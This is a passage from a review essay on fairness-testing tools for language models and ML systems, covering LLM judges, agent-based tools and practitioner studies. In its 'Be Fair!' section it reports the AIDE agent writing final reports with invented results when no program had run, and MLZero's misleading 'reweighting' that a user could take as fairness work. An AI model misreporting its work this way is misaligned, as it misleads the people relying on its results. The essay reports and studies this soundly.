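A company that tested GPT-4o on the first set would greatly overestimate the toxicity of its summaries, which supports the main argument for using one's own prompts. But the choice of model still matters a great deal when the prompts are difficult. On the first set, the models' toxicity results range from 18.1% to 64.5%, a gap of 46 percentage points. For four of the five models, the gap between their own best and worst sets is smaller than that. Bouchard's stronger claim, that results consistently vary more between sets of prompts than between models, therefore does not hold for his own toxicity results.

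The low similarity in the last row is also hard to interpret. Bouchard takes it as a sign that the models treat women and men differently, but a model might give equally varied answers if given the same prompt twice, because there are many ways to finish a sentence about someone's job. The results do not include that comparison. The tone of GPT-4o's answers hardly differed between women and men on these prompts, which suggests that much of the variation could be harmless. The university could check this by running each prompt twice without changing the gender and using the similarity between the two answers as a baseline.

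### The two tools on the four steps

| Step | LangBiTe | LangFair |
|---|---|---|
| Define the bias | User names a concern, the communities and the reason | User supplies real prompts, plus word lists for attributes other than gender and race |
| Specify the analysis | User picks or writes templates and the answers that pass | User answers three questions that lead to a set of measures |
| Implement it | LangBiTe fills in the templates, questions the model and checks the answers | LangFair creates paired prompts, collects the answers and scores them |
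| Judge the result | LangBiTe compares the pass rate with the user's minimum | User decides, without a suggested threshold |

LangBiTe gives users more freedom to define the concern itself. One of the paper's diagrams limits concerns to seven kinds, but the printed grammar accepts any name, and Morales and colleagues write that users can extend the list. Users can also create a test suite from new templates on the website of AIRA, the Luxembourg institute's research group behind the later version. A head of admissions could write a question and its acceptable answer without knowing any statistics.

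Many of the templates, however, ask a model for its opinions about groups, which may not match how it treats people. The chatbot could deny that men are smarter than women and still steer women away from physics. LangFair is more likely to detect this because it uses real prompts, but its standard measures for free text do not count which subjects were recommended to whom. The university could do that itself by recording the subject in each answer and treating "physics or engineering" as the positive outcome, though someone would first have to decide that those subjects matter most. Fairlearn could then compare the rates for women and men.

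For a language model that recommends software libraries, LangFair's recommendation measures compare the lists the model gives for two versions of a prompt, such as one mentioning a man and one mentioning a woman. They do not measure whether the lists favour popular libraries. Coverage would still work, because it needs only the recommended libraries and their popularity.

### Concerns for a particular field or country

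Parziale and colleagues' tool, CAFFE, generates its own pairs of prompts. The tester specifies the prompt's purpose, any earlier conversation and the minimum similarity required between answers. CAFFE draws on 1,508 stereotypes from an existing dataset, which testers can replace with ones from their own field. A hospital, for example, could use prejudices about patients that a general dataset would leave out.

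The paper reports that CAFFE improves detection of unfair answers by up to 60% over an existing method. But CAFFE counts any pair of answers less similar than a set minimum as a violation, so raising the minimum never reduces the number of violations it finds. One example pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men with the same question about straight men, and thoughtful answers to the two might well differ.

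Popular tests use American or Western categories of race, religion and region. *Qistas* (2026) is a protocol for building tests around local categories instead, and its pilot covers regional, religious and historical divisions in Iraq. It also treats unequal refusals, which LangBiTe's reviewer could miss, as a fairness problem. Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere used language models to rewrite sentences from existing tests in the style of Twitter posts or Wikipedia discussions (*Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*). The resulting bias estimates were closer to those from real data.

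Users can also state a concern as a written rule. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model answers, a second judges the answer against 15 guidelines, and a third revises it until the second accepts it. One guideline forbids judging people by sensitive attributes or personal traits. The guidelines are ordinary sentences, so a legal expert could replace them without programming. This is probably the easiest way to state a new concern, but it relies almost entirely on the second model's judgment.

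### How reliable an automated judge is

The 2026 system's evaluation used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in every combination of the three roles, on the same 262 prompts. Grouping the results by judge shows how many violations each model found as judge.

| Model that answered | Model that revised | Violations, GPT as judge | Violations, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 621 | 398 |
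| GPT | Claude | 613 | 368 |
| Claude | GPT | 1,763 | 445 |
| Claude | Claude | 675 | 221 |

GPT flagged between 1.6 and 4 times as many violations as Claude when each served as the judge and the other two roles stayed the same. The totals probably include violations in revised answers, which gives a strict judge more chances to add to its count. Even so, a university that switched judges could easily conclude that its chatbot had become much more or less fair.

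The paper also reports that every answer eventually complied with the guidelines. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the system kept revising each answer until the judge accepted it, in one case 144 times. The judge also never receives the user's question. If a student asked whether men are better at physics and the chatbot replied "Yes, they are", the judge could not determine what the answer meant.

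Typing errors, slang and missing punctuation can also change a judge's verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typing errors and slang to 3,822 answers, removed punctuation, and compared the verdicts before and after. With a realistic amount of all three changes, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B about 12%. Overall, the judges were far more likely to change a verdict from "neutral" to "biased" than the reverse, by up to 120 to 1, although the imbalance was smaller for the more reliable judges. This matters most for text that people type themselves, because a chatbot's answers usually contain few spelling mistakes.

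Comparisons with people are more encouraging. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. For longer conversations, *DyMT-ESB* (2026) reports agreement of 0.79 between a judge and the majority of its annotators. This rose to 0.97 when annotators saw the judge's reasons and could accept its label. The paper rightly does not treat the higher figure as independent agreement, since the reasons may have persuaded the annotators. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people's scores rose and fell with a judge's but covered a narrower range, so a threshold that suits human scores may be wrong for a judge's.

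Bouchard warns that toxicity classifiers like those in LangFair can wrongly flag text that mentions minority groups, which is the text a fairness assessment needs to score. He looked through the highest, lowest and borderline scores and found no systematic errors, but he did not measure the error rate. LangFair users can supply their own toxicity and sentiment classifiers, whereas *LLM BiasScope* (2026), a web application that compares two models side by side, uses ready-made ones to detect and label bias.

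*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that can test the scoring tool as well as the model. It has 33 bias measures and 14 checks for datasets and scoring tools, which, according to the paper, LangFair lacks. The user still has to choose the groups, the score thresholds and what counts as a balanced dataset. For the university's chatbot, staff could also label a sample of answers before they see the judge's verdicts. If they disagree with each other about whether an answer is stereotyped, the guideline probably needs rewriting before any judge can apply it.

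## Assistants and agents that carry out the assessment

Language models can also help to assess other systems, such as one that decides university admissions. A user describes a concern or uploads a table, and an assistant suggests a fairness measure, writes the code or explains the result. An agent carries out several steps without further instructions, for example writing a program, running it and revising it.

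Users can state almost any definition of fairness in plain language, but they then need a way to check that the program measures what they meant. In the most direct test so far, agents either ignored a short request to be fair or misunderstood it.

Four tools handle different parts of the assessment. FairAgent turns a dataset into a model that meets a fairness threshold, and Bita helps testers plan what to test. FairMind estimates the causes of a gap between groups. FairBridge guides people through a questionnaire and needs no language model.

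| Step | FairAgent | Bita | FairMind | FairBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the bias | Suggests the sensitive variable and the outcome | Suggests groups and risks from the user's description of a system | User states the sensitive variable and the outcome | User answers questions that experts wrote |
| Specify the analysis | Suggests a measure; user supplies the data and a threshold | Reviews the user's test plan | User supplies the data and states the role of every other variable | User picks the measures, with suggestions |
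| Implement it | Prepares the data, trains models and adjusts them | User does this | Calculates effects with fixed formulas | Runs ready-made scripts |
| Judge the result | Compares the model with the threshold | User does this | Language model writes a report | User decides, with charts and tables |

### FairAgent: from a dataset to a fairer model

*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application for people with little experience of machine learning. The user uploads a dataset, and ordinary statistical code summarises its columns, missing values and correlations. A language model uses this summary to suggest a sensitive variable and an outcome to predict, and the user can change both.

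FairAgent then prepares the data, trains some conventional models and keeps the best one as a baseline. It applies a mitigation method, which the user can also change, and adjusts the new model's settings until the remaining bias is close to the user's threshold.

Some of these automatic steps involve choices that an admissions office might want to make itself. For example, FairAgent can fill in missing values with averages that take demographic groups into account. A woman with no test score might then get the average score of the other women, so her gender would affect her application even if the model never used the gender column.

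Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent on the Adult dataset and on records of about 27,000 law students, used to predict who will pass the bar examination. They set the threshold at 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01, and repeated each test with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They mitigated bias with adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second model can guess the sensitive variable from its predictions, and with constrained learning, which trains a model under a limit on its bias. The ranges below cover all five language models.

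| Method | Dataset | Measure | Accuracy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adult | Demographic parity | 81.8–83.9% | 0.043–0.050 |
| Adversarial training | Law students | Demographic parity | 72.5–90.7% | 0.048–0.060 |
| Adversarial training | Adult | Equalized odds | 84.0–84.8% | 0.045–0.058 |
| Adversarial training | Law students | Equalized odds | 89.5–90.6% | 0.041–0.053 |
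| Constrained learning | Adult | Demographic parity | 84.2–84.4% | 0.048–0.054 |
| Constrained learning | Law students | Demographic parity | 90.0–90.1% | 0.051–0.052 |
| Constrained learning | Adult | Equalized odds | 85.0–85.1% | 0.047–0.055 |
| Constrained learning | Law students | Equalized odds | 89.7–90.1% | 0.051–0.055 |

Every result is within the tolerance, but FairAgent treats the threshold as a target rather than a limit, and 23 of the 40 gaps are slightly above 0.05. A legal expert who meant 0.05 as a maximum would have to enter a lower number. The results tables also omit the baseline's gap, so they do not show how much bias FairAgent removed.

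The choice of language model made almost no difference with constrained learning, probably because conventional software does the training. With adversarial training, the run with Gemini 2.0 produced a law school model that was only 72.5% accurate, while the other four runs reached about 90%. That model's fairness gap was 0.0497, almost exactly on target, so a user who checked only fairness would have missed the low accuracy.

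FairAgent adds little to the kinds of fairness a user can express. The experiments cover two measures, and Dai and colleagues write that others are easy to add by changing the code. One of their examples is statistical parity, which is another name for demographic parity. A user who cannot program still could not ask for coverage. Dai and colleagues also write that FairAgent reduces development time and the need for expertise, but they report no timings and no test with users.

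### Bita: help with planning the tests

Bita (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) is a chatbot for software testers. When a tester asks a question, Bita searches a collection of research on fairness testing, adds relevant passages to the prompt and sends it to ChatGPT or Gemini. Bita can list possible biases in a system, look for gaps in a test plan and write "charters", short briefs for testers who explore a system without a fixed script. It does not run tests or calculate measures.

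Johnson and colleagues tried Bita on two products. For a sign language translator, it brought up regional dialects and users with different physical abilities, and flagged that the test plan had no older signers and no variation in signing speed. For Smart Lipstick, an AI beauty product, it suggested testing with different skin tones, asymmetrical faces and people with limited motor control.

Someone who started from the columns of the Adult or German Credit datasets would be unlikely to think of signing speed. Suggesting possible harms is probably a good use of a language model, because a poor suggestion matters little if a person decides which ones to follow. But the trial used a fixed set of prompts and no professional testers, and the paper does not report how many suggestions were useful or how many problems Bita missed.

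The paper's comparison with other tools is unreliable. According to the text, 39 of 42 existing tools detect bias and 14 evaluate tests. The table lists only 41 and marks 22 as detecting bias and none as evaluating tests. It also has a "No" under bias detection for AI Fairness 360, which has many measures for detecting bias.

### FairMind: calculated effects and a written report

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a tool that uses fixed formulas to divide a gap between groups among several possible causes. It uses a language model more narrowly, only to explain the results.

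The user names the outcome, the sensitive variable, the mediators and the confounders. A mediator lies on the path from the sensitive variable to the outcome. For example, gender may influence which programme people apply to, and the programme affects their chance of admission. A confounder affects the outcome and is associated with the sensitive variable, but does not result from it.

The two programmes from the OxonFair example show why this matters. The first admits 60% of women and men alike, and 20% of the women but 80% of the men apply to it. The second admits 20% and gets everyone else. The overall difference in admission rates is −0.24. If the user enters the programme as a mediator, with no confounders, the formulas are:

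direct effect = Σ over programmes of (women's admission rate − men's admission rate) × share of men who applied there

= 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0

indirect effect = Σ over programmes of men's admission rate × (share of women who applied there − share of men who applied there)

= 0.60 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.24

The whole gap comes from the choice of programme. If the user enters the programme as a confounder instead, FairMind compares women and men within each programme, finds no difference and classes the entire −0.24 as "spurious", meaning that gender did not cause it. Both results are calculated correctly from the same data, and they differ only because the user made a different claim about the programme.

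Two analyses of the Adult dataset in the paper differ in a similar way. In the first, education is a confounder and working hours are a mediator. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points are a direct effect. The second uses relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The gap is now 17.4 points, of which 16.8 are spurious, and the paper concludes that there is no substantial discrimination. (The overall gap should not depend on the other variables, so the change may come from how FairMind smooths its estimates.)

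The second conclusion seems unsafe. In the original Adult data, "relationship" has values such as "Husband" and "Wife", so it partly reveals a person's gender. FairMind has to compare women and men with the same value, but hardly any women are listed as "Husband" or men as "Wife".

The language model, GPT-5 mini, receives the calculated effects but not the data. Under its prompt, it must follow a fixed report structure, avoid inventing numbers, and identify which group does worse and which effect contributes most. Berarducci and colleagues compared one such report with one that a language model wrote directly from data on 395 students. The direct report contained the wrong total effect and a wrong conclusion about study time. It also took 15,150 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, compared with 5,673 for the other report.

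A single example cannot show how often such errors occur, and a model that writes and runs code should make fewer of them. But FairMind's division of labour also has the advantage that the organisation does not have to send personal data to a language model.

The prompt includes no instruction to state the causal assumptions, so an admissions officer could read that the gap is "spurious" without learning that this depends on how someone classified the choice of programme. Listing the mediators and confounders at the top of each report, with the user's reason for each, would be an easy improvement.

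### FairBridge: questions that experts write in advance

FairBridge comes from AEQUITAS, a European Union research project that is separate from the Aequitas audit toolkit. *Addressing Fairness in AI Systems*, Matteini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, describes the method and the software. Legal, social and technical experts build a graph of questions and possible answers, in which each answer leads to the next question.

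The first questions are general, such as where the organisation will use the system and whether the data represent the population. Later ones cover which measures to use, which columns could stand in for a sensitive variable, and which mitigation method to apply. Some answers trigger scripts that calculate measures or change the data. AEQUITAS distinguishes business users, who make the decisions, from technical users, who carry them out. At the university, these would be the head of admissions and the data scientist.

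FairML's wizard also uses questions, but FairBridge lets experts write a different graph of questions for each field. A hospital's graph could include a question about whether the model predicts illness or only the cost of care.

Experts still have to work out how to turn a legal requirement into questions, which is the hardest part. Matteini acknowledges that the method does not determine this. Changing the graph can also make unfinished questionnaires inconsistent, so the organisation has to keep the old version or start again.

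The experts' technical material needs checking too. Matteini defines disparate impact as the privileged group's rate divided by the unprivileged group's, which reverses the usual order. Under this definition, the university's result would be 1.43 (0.50 / 0.35) instead of 0.70, so it would pass a test that requires at least 0.8.

The project consulted developers, lawyers, ethicists and people from vulnerable groups. They wanted people to stay accountable for decisions, and Matteini concluded that the tool should not automate too much. There is little evidence that FairBridge leads to fairer systems. Matteini reports positive feedback from the project's reviewers and a demonstration on the Adult dataset, but no comparison with teams that worked without the tool.

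### "Be Fair!": agents compared with experts

Machine learning engineering agents produce a finished program from only a dataset and a written request. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested whether such agents can follow an instruction to be fair.

The task was to build a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign and works equally well on light and dark skin. The agents had a training set of more than 17,000 images with skin tone labels. Richter and colleagues tested the resulting models on 656 images from a separate collection balanced between light and dark skin.

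They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. They measured unfairness by the AUC gap, the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the skin tone groups.

Richter and colleagues examined code produced by two agents. AIDE used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and Amazon's MLZero used GPT-4.1. Each agent attempted four versions of the request seven times, for 56 runs in total. Each version added a sentence to the one before.

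| Request | AIDE's programs | MLZero's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the lesions | None used the skin tone column | About half used skin tone as an input; none tried to improve fairness |
| Added: "Be fair towards skin tone" | None used the skin tone column | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted the malignant and benign classes |
| Added: keep the AUC gap minimal | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | Much the same, but 2 of 7 also reported the AUC for each group |
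| Added: examples of methods, such as reweighting groups | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reweighted the skin tone groups |

In response to the second request, MLZero gave different weights to malignant and benign images, which has nothing to do with skin tone. This mistake is hard to notice because a dermatologist who read that the program had "reweighted" the data for fairness could easily believe that it had done what they asked.

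Richter and colleagues compared the agents with a panel of three dermatologists and with three programs written by experts. All three programs trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image model, and kept the version with the best trade-off between overall AUC and the gap. They differed in how thoroughly they cleaned the data. One removed duplicate and noisy images, and another also removed images of irrelevant conditions.

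The experts did better than the agents on both performance and fairness. All the agents' programs had an AUC at least 10 percentage points below that of the dermatologists' decisions. The expert program that removed duplicates had a far smaller AUC gap than any of the agents' programs. The agents' results also varied much more from run to run. AIDE did better than MLZero on both measures and used fewer tokens, about 6 million compared with about 86 million.

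The more detailed requests changed the code but did not reliably make the models fairer. Even when programs gave more weight to under-represented skin tones, the AUC for the darkest skin was often close to 0.5, meaning the models could barely distinguish malignant from benign lesions in that group.

AIDE also produced some final reports with invented results. Because of a bug in how it launched programs, no program worked in some runs, but AIDE still wrote a report. A doctor who could not read the code would have had little reason to doubt the numbers. Richter and colleagues had to repair AIDE before they could complete the experiment.

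The test covered only one task, with seven runs per request. OpenAI released all three language models in April 2025, and the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are much better at programming.

Richter and colleagues did not test these newer models. The models would probably write programs that run and use the skin tone column, and those programs might match the experts'. But if the request does not specify what "be fair" means, even a better model's choice of definition is a guess.

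### Whether plain language solves the problem of expressiveness

The best evidence in favour of plain language comes from *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. In this study, 18 people without AI training, who had no list of fairness measures in mind, first explained in their own words what would make a credit rating system fair. With the researchers' help, they turned their ideas into 47 criteria, 32 of which went beyond any single existing measure.

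Ten criteria required the developer to leave certain information out of the training data, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. The study's software could not express this type of rule, so the researchers wrote code for it during the sessions. A language model could now write that code, including for organisations that have no researchers.

Plain language can also express fairness requirements for groups that are not people. One practitioner in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) wrote the requirement that "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". Writing this requirement, or a similar one about unpopular software libraries, doesn't take a special tool.

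Such sentences have several meanings. "Consistently" could mean that the average error is the same for every type of road, or that no error exceeds some limit. If the head of admissions asks for "an equal chance for women and men", two programs could both run without errors and reach different conclusions. One might compare the admission rates of 0.35 and 0.50 and report a gap, while the other might compare only qualified applicants, find a rate of 0.80 for both groups and report no gap.

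Careful people also make mistakes in this kind of translation. According to the credit study's paper, one participant wanted to compare foreign workers with other workers, counting only loans that lasted no more than a year. The formula printed below that description covers durations from 0 to 24, but the dataset records duration in months, so the formula includes loans of up to two years.

Prompting a model to be fair in general terms can even make its results worse. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had language models write code for 343 decisions about people, such as who is suitable to be a journalist. In one example, the code rejected transgender candidates although the task gave no reason to. Assigning the model a fairness-minded persona increased the bias. When several agents shared the work, telling all of them to be fair gave worse results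 than not mentioning fairness.

A separate checking agent worked much better. It listed the attributes that the task required, treated all others as forbidden and reviewed the code against that list. This reduced bias by 65.1% compared with a single agent that only wrote code. Much of the improvement probably came from the list, which gave the checker something more specific to look for than "bias".

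But a list of forbidden attributes expresses only one idea of fairness. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models wrote whole machine-learning programs, they used a given sensitive attribute as an input about 88% of the time, though they usually dropped irrelevant columns such as favourite colour. Removing gender from the inputs may be sensible, but the university still needs the gender column to compare admission rates, so an assistant that responded to "be fair to women" by deleting the column would make the assessment impossible.

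Some designers avoid these problems by limiting what a language model may decide. In *FAIRGate* (2026), a system for making recommendations fairer, agents choose from a fixed library of policies, and ordinary code checks the result. The agents are not asked to judge whether a list of recommendations is fair. This is safer, but it again limits the assessment to a fixed set of options. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) proposes structured templates that software would turn into rules and test cases. This would leave more room for new definitions of fairness, but the paper only describes a plan.

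People who cannot read code can still check what a program measures by running it on small invented cases. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, two of the women and eight of the men are qualified, and the system admits only those ten. A program that measures statistical parity will report a gap of 0.60, while one that measures equal opportunity will report no gap. The head of admissions only has to decide which result matches the request.

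Two more cases, one obviously fair and one obviously unfair, would expose a verdict that never changes, such as the one MODNESS generated for coverage. The head of admissions should write down the expected answers before seeing the program's. If the assistant writes them, it may carry any misunderstanding of the request into the test. Small cases will not catch every error, such as mishandled missing data, so a data scientist should still review the code when the decisions matter.

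Plain language is therefore more useful for drafting a definition of fairness than for replacing one. In the software library example, an assistant could turn "give unpopular libraries a fair chance" into a short specification with the two groups, the popularity cut-off, the measure and an ideal coverage of 0.80. Fixed code could then do the calculation, as in FairMind. Before anyone relied on the result, a domain expert could read the specification and point out that it ignores whether the libraries suit the project.

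## How the tools are used and what their users ask for

Public code and interviews suggest that few teams write a specification that a domain expert could correct, and that many check a system's accuracy instead of its fairness, or check nothing. Yet in the credit rating study from the previous section, 17 of the 18 participants, none of whom had AI training, produced at least one criterion that no single standard measure covers.

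### What public code shows

In March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 Python fairness libraries, including AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas. They found 1,885 candidates and kept 204 after discarding projects that only mentioned a library in a comment, imported it without using it, or used unrelated software with the same name.

About 71% of these projects were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials on reducing bias. The other 60 addressed an applied problem. Of these, 32 made predictions, 20 analysed data or models, and eight helped people build or run machine-learning systems. Their subjects included credit approval, hospital stays, police use of force and restaurant inspections.

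The true balance between learning and applied use is uncertain. Das and colleagues excluded applied projects with a single contributor but apparently kept tutorials with only one, which makes learning look more common than it is. But some of the applied projects look like coursework. The code for one that predicts hospital stays contains the comment "Is there significant bias in your model for either race or gender?", which reads like an exercise question. Companies keep much of their code private, so we can't tell from GitHub how often banks or employers use these libraries on real decisions.

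Ten of the 60 applied projects directly used a group measure, such as disparate impact. The other 50 used what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, which are supporting functions such as the number of false positives, and did not use a ready-made fairness measure. None of the 60 used a measure of individual fairness or one designed for subgroups, such as women of a particular ethnicity.

If those 50 projects used the supporting functions to build their own measures, that would matter a great deal here. Das and colleagues write that most projects adopted and modified utility metrics, which suggests that some did. But the category is very broad. It includes a function that only prepares a dataset of comments, which they acknowledge has nothing to do with fairness. They also identified measures by matching function names, so they could not tell from the match what a programmer did with the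 result. A programmer who computed coverage in AI Fairness 360 by dividing one count by another would fall into the same category as one who only checked accuracy.

### What users ask the developers

Das and colleagues also collected 989 issues and 3,223 comments from the libraries' GitHub pages, where users report problems and request features. They sorted these texts with topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and named the topics by hand. The largest topics were using datasets (33%), asking for opinions (20%) and preparing a model's input features (12%).

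The paper concludes that developers struggle to understand what fairness means in a given context. This is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. Datasets, opinions and the definition of fairness together make up 55% of the discussions, but the definition of fairness accounts for only about 2% of all discussions. One example is a suggestion to reconsider the words "bias" and "prejudice" in a library's README.

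The requests for opinions may contain more confusion about fairness. According to Das and colleagues, they often concern which fairness problems to look for and which measures to use, but the two examples they cite are about developing the library, specifically whether to change the development process and whether to rely on another software package. People who can't work out what fairness means may also never get as far as posting on a library's GitHub page.

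One user asked how to use several sensitive features together in Fairlearn, another asked how two measures differ, and a third asked the Aequitas developers to add a set of measures. The last request shows that at least some users want measures the toolkits don't offer, but Das and colleagues do not report how many users made such requests.

In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim and colleagues found that enhancement requests took the longest to close in most of the active projects that labelled their issues. Only 19 of the projects in their dataset used such labels, so this may not hold for the rest.

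### How long the tools last

Mim and colleagues listed 61 open-source fairness tools, 43% of them from industry, 40% from universities and 17% from individuals. They trained a classifier on 1,003 other GitHub projects to judge whether a tool was still maintained, then applied it to each tool's record of changes, issues and contributors. They found 32.2% of the tools active, 62.7% inactive and 5.1% archived, meaning the owner had closed the project to changes. More than half (53%) became inactive within their first three years.

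These percentages are imprecise. They correspond to 19, 37 and 3 projects out of 59, not 61, and the paper later counts 20 active and 36 inactive projects. But about a third are active by either count.

Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. Owners of inactive projects tended to have made more of the changes themselves, although this difference could be due to chance. The pattern would fit research software that one person writes for a paper and then abandons. Projects from companies and other organisations outside universities were the most stable.

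An inactive tool can still be useful because the formula for an impact ratio does not change. But a university that repeats its admissions assessment every year may eventually have to switch to another tool, which might calculate the same measure differently.

Mim and colleagues identified only five tools for a specific domain, two from companies and three from individuals.

| Tool | Domain | Origin |
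|---|---|---|
| fairMLHealth | Health care | Company |
| LangTest | Language models | Company |
| siren | Recommendation of online news | Individual |
| fair-energy-ai | Energy management | Individual |
| Embetter | Word embeddings (numerical representations of words) | Individual |

The discussion also describes FairSight, a university project, as domain-specific, which is not quite consistent with the claim that no such tool came from a university. Even with FairSight, only about one tool in ten is domain-specific. The definition of a domain is also broad. It includes language models and word embeddings, which many fields use, so a tool for them does not determine who may be wronged in, say, hiring or medicine.

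### What practitioners say

Practitioners complained early on that the toolkits were hard to apply to their own problems. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) describes a study in which 20 machine-learning practitioners used toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced the decisions even though they presented results poorly, which is worrying.

Thirunahari's *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* summarises a 2021 paper of the same name, in which Lee and Singh compared six toolkits and then interviewed and surveyed practitioners. One gap they found was "limited adaptability of existing toolkits to a customised use case". Practitioners also had little guidance on choosing measures, and found the results either overwhelming or too simplified. In 2022, researchers asked industry practitioners to think aloud as they learned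 to use fairness toolkits, and also found unmet needs.

These complaints came from people who were trying to use a fairness toolkit, but many practitioners do not try to use one. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* reports interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. The interviewers asked the practitioners how they checked whether a system met its fairness requirements.

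| How practitioners checked fairness | Number |
|---|---|
| With fairness measures, such as statistical parity | 3 |
| With general performance measures, such as accuracy | 11 |
| With limited checks or none | 12 |

One of the three who used fairness measures, a data science manager, mentioned statistical parity, equalized odds, calibration and individual fairness, and used Fairlearn to show the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

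General performance measures are poor substitutes for fairness measures. The university's admissions system makes 125 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A second system with the same number of mistakes would have the same accuracy, even if all of them were rejections of qualified women. Some of the practitioners used another general measure, the F1 score in the table, which combines precision and the true positive rate.

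| | University's system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Qualified women admitted | 80% | 37.5% |
| Qualified men admitted | 80% | 100% |

A team that looked only at the first two rows would have no reason to prefer either system.

In these interviews, 12 of the 26 practitioners named problems with data, such as too few examples of some groups, as a challenge in identifying or applying fairness, while only four named definitions and measures. Priorities seem to matter more. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 practitioners left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four considered it a core value. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Even the manager who used Fairlearn said that fairness would lose priority unless someone had made it an explicit product requirement.

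Ten practitioners said that their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and some relied on meetings instead. Such a team could define fairness carefully and still leave no record of the definition for people outside the meeting.

The sample was small and mixed, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Some of the practitioners worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where a system may not make decisions about people. The lack of a fairness measure is less surprising there than in a bank, although a network that serves some districts worse than others could still be unfair.

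### What people without AI training would measure

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* instead draws on the views of people who might be subject to a system's decisions. Lenders had previously approved loans for 12 of the 18 participants. The researchers trained a simple model on German Credit, a common benchmark dataset, to predict whether an applicant was a good or bad credit risk, and it was right 76% of the time.

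After participants had described fairness in their own words, the researchers showed them eight existing measures as examples and introduced a prototype with four modules. The 47 criteria break down as follows. (Some participants created more than one kind, so the last column adds up to more than 18.)

| Module | What participants could do | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing measures | Choose a feature, divide its values into protected and unprotected groups, pick a measure and set a threshold | 15 | 8 |
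| Combined measures | Join several measures with "and" or "or", put them in order of priority, or weight them | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome measures | Build a formula from predictions, true outcomes and features | 6 | 5 |
| Rules about the process | State whether a feature may contribute and how important it may be | 18 | 12 |

Even the criteria that went beyond a single existing measure mostly used familiar mathematics. All eight combinations required every measure in them to be satisfied. Three of the six new outcome measures used the false negative rate, an established measure that the prototype's list did not include. The other three compared groups under extra conditions, as in the earlier example of foreign workers with short loans. This is much like comparing admission rates within one degree programme.

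Participants departed further from common practice in choosing whom to protect. Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure applied it to age or gender. The other 13 used features that the law does not protect. One participant, for example, wanted unskilled workers who were good credit risks to have the same chance of approval as other good risks. This criterion applies a standard measure, equal opportunity, to an unusual group. Another participant wanted to protect applicants under 25 and those over 65, while researchers who use this dataset typically protect only those under 25.

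Fairlearn could compute both comparisons today, but a data scientist who followed earlier papers on German Credit would probably never try them.

The rules about the process are harder to handle with tools that receive only a table of decisions. Ten rules banned certain features, and eight others allowed more features but limited their influence. One participant wanted gender and age to have no weight in the model, savings to have some, and credit history to have more than any other feature.

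Rules about weights also need care because, in a simple model like this one, a feature's weight depends on its unit. If a developer records the length of a loan in years instead of months, the weight must be 12 times as large to give the same predictions. A rule that credit history must outweigh loan length could therefore pass with one unit and fail with the other, unless the developer first puts all features on a common scale.

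Participants also had to decide how much unfairness to accept. Most set limits between 0% and 20%, and 16 of the 18 used a single fixed limit for each criterion. The other two wanted the limit to depend on the situation. Participants with several criteria commonly required only some of them to pass. Most toolkits leave that decision to whoever reads the results.

The researchers gave participants a lot of help, explaining the measures and assisting with formulas and code in sessions that averaged about 95 minutes. They told participants that the eight measures were only examples, but seeing them may still have made standard measures more popular. The researchers recruited participants through one university's notices and social media, and the average age was 31, so people with other experiences of credit might well choose different criteria.

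### Whether non-specialists can read the measures

A fairness measure is of limited use to people who misread the result. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could correctly interpret FairAware, a dashboard for a system that recommends job vacancies. They recruited 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers online. The data described 10,000 invented candidates and included deliberate biases, so the researchers knew the right answers.

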